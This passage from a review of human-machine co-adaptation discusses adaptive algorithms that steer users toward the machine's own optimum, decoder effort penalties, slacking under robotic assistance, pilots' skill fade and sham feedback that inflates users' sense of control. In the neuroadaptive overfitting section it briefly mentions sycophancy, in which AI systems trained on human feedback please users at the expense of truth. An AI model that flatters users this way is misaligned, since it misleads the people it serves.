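The third experiment reversed this. The algorithm tried two slightly different slopes in successive 20-second rounds, then shifted the slope in the direction that lowered its own cost. After ten steps, the participants' cursors were close to zero, the machine's optimum.

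The person's cost shows why this works. With m = s × h, it becomes

(1/2 − s/3 + 7s²/30) h² + (2/15 − 22s/75) h + 12/125

The first term is smallest at h = 0, so only the middle term gives the person a reason to move the cursor away from zero. The middle term vanishes when 22s/75 = 2/15, or s = 5/11. At this slope, the machine's response cancels whatever the person gains by moving the cursor, so the person does best by keeping it at zero. If m stayed at 0, moving the cursor to −0.13 would lower the person's cost from 0.096 to 0.087. But with s at 5/11, m moves too, and the cost rises to 0.103.

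The algorithm reached this region using only its own cost under two slopes, without knowing the person's cost or the formula above. The final slopes were still measurably above 5/11, and the remaining distance from zero was close to statistically significant (p-values of 0.06 and 0.07). The evidence therefore supports an outcome near the machine's optimum better than one exactly at it. Repeat experiments gave similar outcomes when the slope started at 0 and when the person's cost had a quite different mathematical form.

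The person in this game passes three of the four tests of effective control. Every mouse movement changes the machine's number, the change is immediate, and the person is free to hold the cursor still. No software blocks or outweighs a command. The person fails only the test of whose goal prevails. In another set of repeats, Chasnov and colleagues moved the machine's optimum to nine different positions, and the participants' actions moved with it, although the instructions stayed the same.

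When the machine steers the person to the machine's own optimum, the person's cost is 20% higher than when they lead, but a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium, where neither party steers. Judging by results alone, a user might therefore prefer a device that steers them to one that doesn't.

### How far the result carries

The person and the machine each controlled a single number in the game. Isa (2024) simulated the first experiment with 64 numbers for the person and 128 for the machine, and again found that faster adaptation moved the outcome from the Nash equilibrium towards the one in which the person leads. The simulation used algorithms in place of people and did not include the machine that adjusts its rule.

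The experimenters also decided what the participants should want. Someone with a robotic arm on their wheelchair may care about speed one day and about not spilling the next. A machine that takes twenty rounds to adjust its slope may be adjusting to a preference that has already changed. The experiment took only 10 to 14 minutes, so it doesn't show what people would work out over months of use.

Perhaps most important, the participants could not see the machine's number, whereas the wearer of an exoskeleton feels the device push. Someone who understood the third game could also refuse to be steered. People who respond as well as they can to each new slope are easier to steer than people who have good reason to hold their position. Suppose a participant kept the cursor at 0.2 whatever the bar did. The machine's cost would then be 0.02 × (s − 1)² + 0.02, which is lowest at s = 1, so the algorithm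 would return to the slope at which the person leads. The participant would have to accept a higher cost for a while (0.112 instead of 0.096 at a slope of 5/11) to get a lower one later (0.080).

According to Chasnov and colleagues, a person could reason at the machine's level, but the machine could then go one level higher, and so on, in theory without end. They didn't see this escalation, possibly because people and machines both have limited computing resources. They suggest that it may be necessary to limit the algorithms when the machine's goals conflict with the person's.

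### An algorithm that finds the person's optimum

The same kind of probing can also benefit the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) designed an algorithm for a machine that shares the person's cost function but can't see it. The machine has to find the pair of actions with the lowest cost by watching what the person does.

The machine keeps a guess about the best pair of actions and tests it in two ways each round. First it holds its own action at the guessed value and records where the person goes. Then, starting from the guess, it moves its action one-for-one with the person's and records where the two end up. If the person has no reason to leave the guessed point in either test, the person's cost is flat there in both directions. If the cost is also bowl-shaped, the guess is the person's optimum.

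In the experiment, the cost was h²/2 + m²/2, with its minimum at zero. If the machine's guess for the person's action is correct, at 0, but its guess for its own action is 0.64, then m = h + 0.64 in the second test. The person's best response is h = −0.32, which lowers m to 0.32 and halves the total cost. The person's part of the cost rises, but the machine's part falls by more. The machine then takes 0.32 as its new guess. If the person always responds perfectly, the error halves each round and is below 0.001 after ten rounds.

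Eighty people played this version, ten for each of the machine's eight starting guesses, and the guesses quickly moved close to the optimum. The same happened in three larger games with 20 people each, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. Participants had to pass attention checks by finding the best cursor position, so the results describe people who could do the task. Isa and colleagues say that pilot tests with the costs from the earlier games also converged, but they do not report the data. If that is right, the same person with the same cost would finish at 0.096 under one algorithm and at 0 under the other. Both algorithms vary how closely the machine follows the person's hand and record what happens, so a user might not be able to tell from this probing which one they were using.

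Isa and colleagues hope to use the method in exoskeletons but have not yet tried it. Engineers who want to minimise a wearer's energy use now have to measure the wearer's breathing. The algorithm works only if people respond to changes in cost. In the game, they could see these changes immediately, but walkers may take some time to notice that one setting tires them more than another.

Other controllers estimate the person's cost function directly, and the one in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* does so while the person is using the device. Ten people performed a tracking task, actively for 60 seconds and passively for another 60, in both orders. When they were active, the controller's estimate of how much they cared about position rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds. It dropped rapidly when they became passive. A controller could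 use this estimate to give way when the person is trying, but 15 seconds is a long time if the device is already making the wrong movement. The estimate also assumes that people behave as the controller's model predicts, which is why the paper calls the outcomes "apparent" Nash equilibria.

### Muscle signals and the decoder's learning rate

In a muscle-signal interface, the machine's learning changes what the user's commands mean. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues applied game theory to this case in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Fourteen people wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and contracted their muscles to make a cursor follow a target. A decoder translated the muscle activity into the cursor's velocity and kept adapting to the user.

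The experiment varied the decoder's learning rate and its effort penalty. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the decoder from its old settings towards those that best fit the latest data. The effort penalty discourages large settings, which would turn small muscle signals into fast cursor movements. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper, Madduri (2024) reports that the learning rate affected both how well people tracked the target and what they learned, and that some rates can disrupt co-adaptation. The decoder's starting settings did not affect performance.

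A calculation shows how a high learning rate could do harm. Let e be the muscle activity the user produces for each unit of speed they want, and d the speed the decoder produces for each unit of muscle activity. The cursor moves as intended when e × d = 1. If e is 0.5 and d is 1, the cursor moves at half the intended speed. If the user and the decoder both correct the whole error at the same time, e and d both double, and the cursor moves at twice the intended speed. Both then halve, and the cycle starts again. If the user still corrects the whole error but the decoder raises d by only 19%, a quarter of the correction on a logarithmic scale, the cursor is 19% too fast after the first round and 4% too slow after the second, and the error soon disappears.

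A decoder that makes large updates keeps changing its rule, so what the user has just learned may already be out of date. In the cursor-and-bar game, a faster machine was better for the person, but at its fastest that machine followed one unchanging rule, to copy the cursor, and people could learn to use it.

The effort penalty had a subtler effect. It changed how much effort users made without changing how well they tracked the target. A simplified version of the game explains how this can happen. Suppose the user and the decoder both want e × d close to 1, and each also has a cost for its own effort:

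c_user = (1 − ed)² + p e²

c_decoder = (1 − ed)² + q d²

where p and q set how much effort counts. Without the effort terms, every pair with e × d = 1 is equally good, whether the user or the decoder does most of the work. With them, setting each party's slope to zero gives

1 − ed = √(pq) and e/d = √(q/p)

If p and q are both 0.01, the cursor is 1% too slow and the user and the decoder contribute equally. If the designer raises the decoder's penalty q to 0.04, the cursor is still only 2% too slow, but e/d becomes 2 and the user has to work about 40% harder. An engineer who looked only at the cursor would hardly notice the difference, but the user would feel the extra effort. By choosing q, the designer therefore partly controls how hard the user's muscles work, and the user may not know the setting exists.

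A device can be designed to shift its user's effort. In Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, a University of Washington news article, project co-leader Sam Burden suggests that a rehabilitation device could draw out muscle activity that is hard to ask a patient for. A patient who has agreed to that goal may welcome the extra work. A consumer wristband could use the same method to shift effort in whatever way benefits its maker. Meta's research arm helped fund the study, and Meta makes a muscle-signal wristband.

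### Did the users learn?

To describe how users adapted, Madduri and colleagues estimated an "encoder", a table of numbers that relates a person's muscle activity to the positions and movements of the target and the cursor. They fitted it by linear regression over short time windows in which the decoder stayed fixed. They took a change in the encoder from one window to the next as evidence that the user had adapted.

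Waggoner (2026) objects in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the encoder describes the whole loop, and that one cannot in general infer the user's own learning from it. When the decoder changes, the cursor moves differently, so the user faces different situations. The estimated encoder may then change even though the user follows the same rule as before.

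Suppose a hypothetical user contracts their muscles by one unit per centimetre of cursor error, up to a maximum of five units. Early on, when the decoder is poor, the errors are around 10 centimetres and the user responds with 5 units, so the regression gives half a unit per centimetre. Later, when the decoder is better, the errors are around 2 centimetres and the user responds with 2 units, so the regression gives one unit per centimetre. The user appears to have become twice as responsive, even though they have learned nothing.

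Waggoner's formal proof covers the opposite case, a user who changes while the estimated encoder stays the same. This does limited damage, because the changes must either cancel out within each window or involve combinations of conditions that rarely appear in the data. A user who became steadily more responsive from one window to the next would normally show up in the estimates. An unchanged user who seems to learn would be a more serious problem, but Waggoner argues for this case without proving it. It also requires a user whom a linear formula describes badly. If a person's muscle activity were a fixed linear function of what they saw, plus unrelated noise, the regression would give about the same answer whatever the decoder did. People have delays, limits and plans, so the objection is plausible, but further tests are needed to determine how large the error is.

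Waggoner accepts that the decoder's settings changed the joint behaviour of the person and the machine. This is enough for an engineer who wants a cursor that tracks well, but it does not establish that the machine has shaped the person. If users have changed how they respond, they may carry the new habit to the next device. If they are only responding to different situations, the effect should end when the decoder returns to its old settings.

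To separate the two, Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder that do not depend on the user's actions. Because the changes are independent of the user and their timing is known, the experimenter can measure the user's response to them separately from the rest of the loop. If the user responds differently to the same change at the end of training than at the beginning, the user has probably learned something. Waggoner also suggests fitting a model that includes the user's hidden internal state, with limits on how that state can change, or running longer experiments that restart the decoder less often, so that lasting changes stand out from temporary ones.

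Random changes would disturb the user somewhat, and the resulting data could be used for more than one purpose. The algorithm in Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment made small changes of this kind to estimate how people would respond, and the algorithm in the third used them to bring people to its own optimum. A manufacturer that ran such tests on its customers could use the results to adapt the device to them or to steer them.

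Researchers can also check the regression on a simulated user, whose learning they know completely because they programmed it. Hodossy and Farina (2026), in *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements*, built a virtual hand with 39 muscle-tendon units that produces artificial muscle signals. A learning algorithm first taught it to bend its fingers in many patterns, and they trained a decoder on the resulting signals. They then froze the decoder and let the virtual user adapt to it, which improved the decoder's accuracy or reduced the muscles' effort. With an adaptive decoder in place of the frozen one, researchers could compare the estimated encoder with what the virtual user had actually learned. But a method that passed this test could still fail on people, who may learn in ways the simulation does not include.

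## Does continued assistance weaken the person's ability to control?

In the muscle-signal experiment, the decoder's effort penalty changed how hard people worked without changing how well they tracked the target. Assistance can also lower effort while the movement still looks good, because people tend to do less when a machine removes the error. Rehabilitation researchers call this slacking, which *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the movement error is small. Someone who slacks has not necessarily become less able, and may return to full effort as soon as the help stops. An experimenter therefore has to test the person without assistance to find out whether it has weakened their control.

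### A model of slacking

*Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) describes how a person's muscle force changes from one movement to the next. Each new force is a fraction f of the last force plus a gain g times the last error. Because f is below 1, the force fades unless new errors renew it. The paper's robot follows a rule of the same form, with its own f and g.

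In a simplified version, a movement needs a total effort of 1, and the error is whatever is missing:

error = 1 − P − R

P_new = f_P × P + g_P × error

R_new = f_R × R + g_R × error

where P is the person's effort and R is the robot's. Each effort settles where the amount that fades equals the amount that the error adds. With f = 0.9 and g = 0.2, the person's effort settles at twice the error. With f = 0.8 and g = 0.2, the robot's settles at exactly the error. The two efforts and the error have to add up to 1, so the error is 0.25, the person supplies 0.5 and the robot 0.25.

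Only the robot's f varies in the table, and all the numbers are illustrative. The last column gives α, the robot's share of the total force. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* also uses α to measure assistance.

| Robot's f | Person's effort | Robot's effort | Error | Robot's share (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
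| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An engineer who looked only at the error would choose the last row, where the person's effort decays. With f at 1, the robot never reduces its force when things go well, so it keeps adding force until no error is left to renew the person's effort. If the person starts at the unaided level of 0.67, their effort halves in about 18 movements and is below 0.1 after 50.

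Suppose the robot with f = 0.98 suddenly switches off. The error jumps from 0.08 to 0.85, but the person's effort climbs back to 0.65 within ten movements. Slacking is quickly reversible in the model because the model includes no skill that could fade with disuse. The first few movements still go badly, and the first one may be enough to spill a hot drink if the person is holding one.

### Testing the model on a treadmill

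Emken and colleagues tested their controller on ten healthy people. As each person walked on a treadmill, a robot pushed one lower leg upwards during its forward swing with a force of about 6% of body weight, making the person step too high. This push stood in for an injury. The robot could also help by cancelling part of the push. Without help, people learned to counteract the push within tens of steps. To check for this learning, the team sometimes switched off both the push and the help for one step without warning. Someone who has learned to press the leg down will then step too low, which researchers call an after-effect.

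The team calculated how fast the help should fade from

f_robot = f_person / (1 + λK²)

where K is the stiffness of the leg and λ sets how heavily the designer penalises the robot's force. In earlier tests, people's average f was 0.76 and K was 3.0 newtons per centimetre. With λ at 0.1, the robot's f comes to 0.40. When errors are small, the robot then drops 60% of its force with each step, while the average person drops 24%. Any positive λ makes the robot's force fade faster than the person's.

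With this controller, people made much smaller errors at first. The help then decreased, but never to zero, because the robot kept reacting to the ordinary variation in people's steps. A second version largely ignored errors within three standard deviations of the person's usual step height. Its help faded to zero, returning only briefly after an unusual step, and the after-effects were about as large as in people who had learned without help.

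Four people also walked with the robot's f set to 0.90, above the human average. Once the forces had settled, the robot was cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the after-effects disappeared. These people walked well but had not learned to counteract the push themselves. Emken and colleagues conclude that the robot must reduce its help faster than the person reduces their effort.

People varied widely around the average. The standard deviation of the human f was 0.21, so someone two standard deviations below the average would have an f of 0.34, and even a robot set to 0.40 would withdraw its help too slowly. The four walkers failed to learn a new skill over a few hundred steps, which is different from losing an old one. The paper stresses that the experiment is not rehabilitation, which takes months and has to deal with weakness, fatigue and spasticity.

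### What happens in rehabilitation

Therapists have long tried to give patients as little help as possible. Robots can follow the same principle, known as assist-as-needed. According to *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*, such a robot leaves the patient in control while they can move independently and helps only when their performance falls below an acceptable level. But this kind of help may slow learning because it keeps errors small. Emken and colleagues note that when large errors are safe, people may learn faster from a robot that amplifies them.

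Patients seem to respond to how the robot behaves. *Patient-cooperative control increases active participation of individuals with SCI* (Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener, 2010) compared four modes of a walking robot in eleven people with incomplete spinal cord injury, who participated more actively under cooperative control. The study covered a single session, so it shows a change in effort rather than in recovery. Slacking is also not inevitable. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, two patients received help that would have increased if their movements had become less smooth. The help did not increase over five trials, which suggests that both patients stayed active.

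Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the therapy it was compared with. One used an early walking robot whose designers had not actively addressed slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive. Both results fit the theory, but two trials are little evidence, and Reinkensmeyer helped develop both the theory and several therapy devices.

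Most trials cannot isolate the effect of assistance. *Patient performance assessment methods for upper extremity rehabilitation in assist-as-needed therapy strategies* describes one in which 24 stroke patients received routine care plus either robot therapy or an equal amount of conventional training. Both groups improved, but their treatments differed in much more than the strength of the physical assistance.

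In *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026) pooled nine randomised trials, with 272 stroke survivors in total, in which the groups differed mainly in the help the robot gave. The assisted groups improved by about 0.43 standard deviations more on a standard test of arm impairment. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.86, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

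This result is evidence against the idea that assistance generally harms recovery, but we can learn little from it about slacking, which is a difference in effort. Choudhuri and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of assistance at equal effort, so they left out trials in which one group seemed to participate more actively than the other. The trials also differ in what they compared: some compared assistance with no assistance, one compared strong help with weak help, and another compared assist-as-needed with constant guidance, where the "experimental" group may have received less help than the control group.

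*A comparison of the effects and usability of two exoskeletal robots* reports a trial of powered and unpowered arm support in people with chronic stroke, using similar games and the same amount of training. The groups did not differ in impairment or in what they could do with the arm. The powered group moved faster straight away, while the unpowered group kept more of its gains in smoothness and scored better on function and social participation. Help that improves a movement immediately may therefore produce less lasting improvement than making the movement oneself. This evidence is weak because the groups differed on only some measures.

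### Exoskeletons that are meant to save effort

Designers of exoskeletons for healthy walkers usually want the wearer's muscles to do less. To achieve this, engineers can tune the device on the wearer by trying a pattern of assistance, measuring how much energy the person uses, and letting an algorithm choose the next pattern. According to *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), this tuning takes a lot of time and special equipment, and engineers have to repeat it for each user and condition.

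Yuan and colleagues moved the process into a simulation. A virtual person with 26 muscles first learned to walk, then to carry the weight of a hip exoskeleton. Next, the exoskeleton's software learned when to push while the virtual person's behaviour stayed fixed. Finally, both adapted to each other. The training rewarded low activity in the hip muscles, so it favoured a virtual person who did less of the work.

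The team then put the software on a real exoskeleton weighing nearly six kilograms, and eight healthy adults walked with it. Wearing it unpowered increased the energy they used to walk by 13.1%. Switching on the assistance reduced energy use by 19.7% compared with the unpowered device, to 9.1% below walking without an exoskeleton. The wearers' hips also moved through a larger range, 62 degrees instead of 44. The software no longer changed at this stage, so only the people could adapt.

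Yuan and colleagues' participants probably had time to adapt to the assistance, since they had practised with it on for ten minutes. *Learning to walk with a wearable robot in 880 simple steps* (Haufe, Kober and colleagues, 2021) studied how eight newcomers adapted to a different device. At the 110 steps a minute that Yuan and colleagues' participants walked, the 880 steps in that title would take eight minutes.

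Yuan and colleagues measured walking without the exoskeleton before and after about twelve minutes of powered walking. The two measurements differed by an average of 6.9%, in no consistent direction across participants. The study was not designed to test whether the assistance made people worse at walking without it. This comparison would probably have revealed a large, immediate loss of efficiency, but not a slow loss of strength over months of daily use.

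Some devices limit slacking because they need a signal from the wearer. In *Biomechanics and energetics of walking in powered ankle exoskeletons using myoelectric control*, an exoskeleton responded to the activity of a calf muscle and raised its gain when that activity fell. The paper suggests that wearers could slack only to a point, because a higher gain also amplifies noise in the signal, which would eventually disturb their walking. Because this limit depends on control getting worse, it is a poor safeguard for someone who is already unsteady.

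### Pilots' manual skills

Unlike the people on the treadmill, airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they spend years supervising an autopilot. Bainbridge expected skills to fade under such conditions, and later simulator studies partly support her.

In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach to a runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues had found in 2010 that pilots' very recent hand-flying was related to how they moved the controls.

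In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They reached a more reassuring conclusion about hand-flying, judging manual control and instrument scanning to be mostly intact even in pilots who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

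The findings are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still fly acceptably. None of the studies assigned pilots to years with or without automation, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the results. For example, long-haul pilots also make fewer landings. But if Casner and colleagues are right, someone who supervises a machine may keep the ability to steer it longer than the ability to work out what it is doing, and most takeovers need both.

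### Neuroadaptive overfitting

An adaptive assistant might learn to encourage slacking. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) proposes the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for a loop that increasingly optimises for short-term signs of success, such as low effort or quick acceptance, while the user's lasting goals suffer. Nagarajan compares this to sycophancy, in which AI systems trained on human feedback learn to please their users at the expense of the truth.

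Suppose the software in the woman's powered arm counts every movement she does not correct as a success and gives more help the next time. Over several weeks, she gets her drinks faster and corrects the arm less often, which the software records as steady progress. But she may be correcting it less because she has stopped paying attention, and she may be getting coffee more often when she wanted water.

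For this to count as neuroadaptive overfitting, the assistance has to change over repeated use in response to the user or the context. A fixed rule that always helps too much is ordinary over-assistance. A short-term measure also has to improve while an outcome that the researchers chose in advance gets worse:

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

where P is the short-term measure and G is the lasting goal. Finally, the divergence has to come from the assistance policy and not just from errors in the decoder.

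Nagarajan's paper is a perspective article with no new data, so this remains a hypothesis. The treadmill robot with f = 0.90 comes close to an example, because its help adapted to people's errors and kept those errors small while the people failed to learn. But the rule that set the robot's force never changed. Nagarajan's definition also covers changes in a policy's "effective behavior", which could include almost any feedback controller, so researchers would need a sharper boundary between over-assistance and overfitting.

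Nagarajan also cites the muscle-signal experiment. It shows that effort and performance can change independently, but it doesn't show that users suffer any lasting loss, and Waggoner questions how much it reveals about how users themselves adapt.

Nagarajan proposes several tests. Researchers could hold the decoded brain signals constant and vary only the assistance, or increase the assistance in steps and look for the point where task performance still improves but the lasting outcome does not. They could also withdraw the assistance under controlled conditions and measure what the user retains. Holding the signals constant is easy with a recording but hard in a live loop, because users send different signals when the arm behaves differently. Researchers running live experiments would probably have to settle for using the same decoder in every group.

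A convincing experiment would also have to separate the effect of adaptation from that of the amount of help. One group of arm users could receive assistance that adapts to them, while each person in a second group receives the same sequence of assistance as a partner in the first, regardless of their own behaviour. Both groups would regularly fetch a cup with the assistance off. If the first group got faster with help but worse without it, and the second did not, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. If both groups got equally worse without help, over-assistance would be enough to explain the decline. If neither group got worse, there would be much less reason to worry, at least for that device and period.

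### When dependence is a good bargain

Reduced effort, treated so far as a possible loss, may be a gain for someone with a permanent disability. If the woman's arms will never move again, struggling with a robotic arm will not restore their movement. In the slacking model, the robot with f = 1 leaves the person with no error and no work, which is a bad result for a patient in training but a good one for someone who just wants a drink. Many people similarly depend on glasses or a wheelchair for life. Nagarajan accepts that some users may deliberately choose speed or autonomy over fine control, and that extensive assistance can reduce fatigue and make brain-controlled devices practical at home.

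Training can also take more time and effort than most people can give. Reinkensmeyer describes a large stroke trial in which participants trained for up to six hours a day and wore a mitt on their good hand for 90% of their waking hours. He believes it is nearly impossible for today's rehabilitation to provide enough practice for more than a modest effect on the hand. His group also found that people with a poor sense of their fingers' position did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training, and about half of stroke survivors have some such deficit.

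Continued assistance is a worse trade if the disability only seems permanent. Reinkensmeyer finds it unsatisfactory to leave severely impaired patients out of training, and his group has developed an arm support that lets them practise in their wheelchairs, adding about 300 movements a day without direct supervision. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites a trial in which 20 extra hours of training helped most in the subacute phase, the early months after a stroke. Heavy assistance in that period could hinder a patient's recovery more than the same assistance years later.

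Even with a permanent disability, the woman still needs the skill to command the device, which includes sending a clear signal, noticing when the arm is heading for the wrong cup, and correcting it. If lack of practice cut her strongest command from the machine's full strength to a quarter of it, the highest α she could reverse under linear blending would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and she could no longer override assistance set between those values. She can decide what she drinks without moving her own arm, but not if she also loses the ability to correct the robotic one.

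## Does a device that feels like part of the body remain under the user's control?

If a device feels like part of the body, its user may not notice when it stops following their commands. Suppose the woman has used her powered arm for years and no longer thinks of it as a machine. When it brings her the coffee, she feels that she reached for it. That feeling combines a sense of ownership, that the arm belongs to her, with a sense of agency, that she caused its movement. Either can occur without the other. If a doctor lifts your arm, it still feels like yours, but you don't feel that you raised it. In a driving game, you can feel that you are steering the car without feeling that it is part of your body.

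Neither feeling shows whether the arm would have fetched the water if she had steered towards it.

### Why a movement feels like one's own

In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) call the comparator account an influential view of agency. On this account, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will look and feel like, then compares that prediction with the actual sensations. The movement feels self-made if they match, and odd or as if someone else had caused it if they don't.

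But a match between prediction and result does not prove that the command caused the movement. If the woman expects the hand to go to the coffee and the software takes it there regardless of her signals, the two still match. People can even feel agency without giving any command. *Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion* describes an experiment in which people kept still and watched another person's hands move where their own would be. When they heard instructions for the movements beforehand, they felt some control over the hands.

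Motor predictions alone do not easily explain that result. According to cue integration theory, the brain combines these predictions with other evidence, including beliefs, intentions and the situation. Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, distinguish an immediate feeling of agency, which depends mostly on sensation and movement, from a considered judgement of agency, which depends more on beliefs.

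### Questionnaires and intentional binding

Researchers usually measure the judgement with a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree that they caused a movement or that a device felt like their own. To measure the feeling, many use intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Suppose a lamp lights up 200 milliseconds after a button press. If someone estimates the delay at 150 milliseconds when they press the button themselves and at 190 milliseconds when another person pushes their finger down on it, the binding effect is the difference of 40 milliseconds.

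Mariano and colleagues used both measures in virtual reality. Participants switched on a virtual light bulb by pressing a real button, or kept still while the experimenter pressed it with their finger. The bulb lit up after 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds. One group of 35 had a virtual body whose hands stayed still, and another 35 had one whose hands moved with their own. Both groups reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. Binding appeared only in the group with moving hands, and only at the 200-millisecond delay.

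Pressing the button always lit the bulb in both groups, so binding was absent in many conditions where the person had complete control over the bulb. An engineer who tested a prosthesis with a loop delay of 400 milliseconds might therefore find no binding, even if the hand followed every command. Questionnaire answers distinguished active from passive presses, but participants knew who had pressed the button. A harder test would use a device that the person and the machine move together, where the person cannot see what each contributed.

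### A forearm that moves by itself

*Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment* (Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) tested how people experience a limb that completes their movement for them. Nineteen male students wore a headset that showed them a virtual body with a robotic left forearm, while a brace kept their real left elbow straight. They moved the upper arm towards a ball, and once the elbow was close enough, the software bent the forearm to reach it. The forearm took 125, 250 or 500 milliseconds, or 1, 2 or 4 seconds, to bend. After every 15 reaches at one speed, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the forearm's movements seemed to be theirs (agency) and how much it felt like their own arm (ownership).

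Both ratings were higher when the movement took half a second or one second than when it took 125 milliseconds or 4 seconds. Hapuarachchi and colleagues suggest that the middle speeds felt natural because people take about a second to reach for something at their own pace. They did not measure how long their own participants would take to make the same reach.

The software chose the forearm's movement at every speed. Participants decided when it started, and they could shift the fingertip slightly by moving the upper arm. Ratings were low both when the movement took 125 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to react, and when it took 4 seconds, which left the most time to adjust. If the ratings had measured control, they should have been lowest at 125 milliseconds and highest at 4 seconds. Participants had to touch the ball as quickly as possible, so a slow forearm may have felt less like theirs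 because it delayed them. Timing also affected how much in control people felt in the grip-reflex experiment by Davis and colleagues. A designer can apparently make an automatic movement feel more like the user's own by changing its speed, without giving the user any more control over it.

Participants also took longer to bring the upper arm into position when the machine-driven forearm moved more slowly. They may have adopted the machine's pace or seen little point in hurrying.

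The virtual forearm had no weight and put no force on the body, so a real one may feel different. There was also only one ball, and it was always visible, so participants could predict where the forearm would go, and it never chose a different target from theirs. Researchers could test whether people disown a movement that feels natural but goes against their wishes by asking the same questions with two balls and a forearm that sometimes picks the wrong one.

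### Feeling in control of a cursor

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, separated what people wanted from what the device did. Fifteen people in two experiments imagined clasping their left or right hand, whichever an arrow indicated. A decoder used signals from their scalps to move a cursor left or right. The experimenters admitted only people who had learned to do this well. They then delayed the cursor, reversed its direction or moved it at random. After each trial, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

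| What moved the cursor | Trials in which participants felt in control |
|---|---|
| Their brain signals, without added delay | 84% |
| Their brain signals, 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Their brain signals, in reverse | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| A random program | 39% |

The reversed cursor depended on the brain signals as much as the normal one did, so participants could have steered it by imagining moving the other hand if the instructions had allowed it. The random cursor did not depend on the brain signals at all, yet participants felt in control of it at least as often as they did of the reversed one.

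Whether participants felt in control depended on how long the cursor moved in the direction of the arrow. When it did so around 62 to 68% of the time, they were as likely to say yes as no, whether the cursor was normal, late, reversed or random. After Evans and colleagues accounted for this, the accuracy of the decoded signals explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in the answers. When the cursor was reversed without a delay, it went the right way only while the decoder decoded the wrong direction, so participants felt most in control when their decoded signals were least accurate. With software that corrects a user's errors, like the AI copilots for cursors and robotic arms, users may likewise feel more in control the more errors it corrects, even if their own signals contribute less.

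Delays of less than a second did not measurably change the answers. The woman might therefore not notice a delay of about half a second, although it is long enough to make her arm unstable when she corrects quickly. However, the cursor in the experiment was already sluggish because it followed an average of the last second of brain activity. With ordinary body movements, delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken the sense of agency.

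The participants also had only visual feedback. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) point out in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* that these interfaces lack the sensations that come with moving a limb. Bertoni and colleagues analysed data from a man with tetraplegia who could feel the movement as well as see it. An implant in his motor cortex detected which hand movement he was attempting, and electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles carried it out. In some trials, the stimulation produced the opposite movement, for example opening the hand instead of closing it. A virtual hand, which covered his real one, showed either the movement he was attempting or its opposite. When what he saw and what he felt both matched his attempt, he consistently said that he had generated the movement, and when neither matched, he consistently denied it.

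When sight and touch disagreed, the timing of a slow brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement predicted his answer better than either sense did. Identical movements could therefore feel different to him depending on the state of his brain before the hand moved. Although these results come from one person, they suggest that a sense of touch helps users recognise a wrong movement, but only if the sensation is accurate.

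### When help feels like skill

Designers can deliberately raise the sense of agency. *Mine Works Better* reviews experiments with "sham" feedback, in which a device responds as if the user had succeeded although the decoder has detected no success. In one experiment, participants controlled a robot through a brain interface that responded to 80% of their attempts. When the experimenters added another 10% of sham successes, the average agency rating rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In another, flattering feedback helped people who had produced few usable signals but made those who had been good at it worse, so users can feel more capable even as their performance declines.

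Sham feedback is not always convincing. In *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, people reported agency over a robotic hand while they trained with sham feedback, but in the next phase their ratings fell below the threshold the experimenters had set in advance for agency. The ratings were also lower than with genuine feedback, though that difference could be due to chance.

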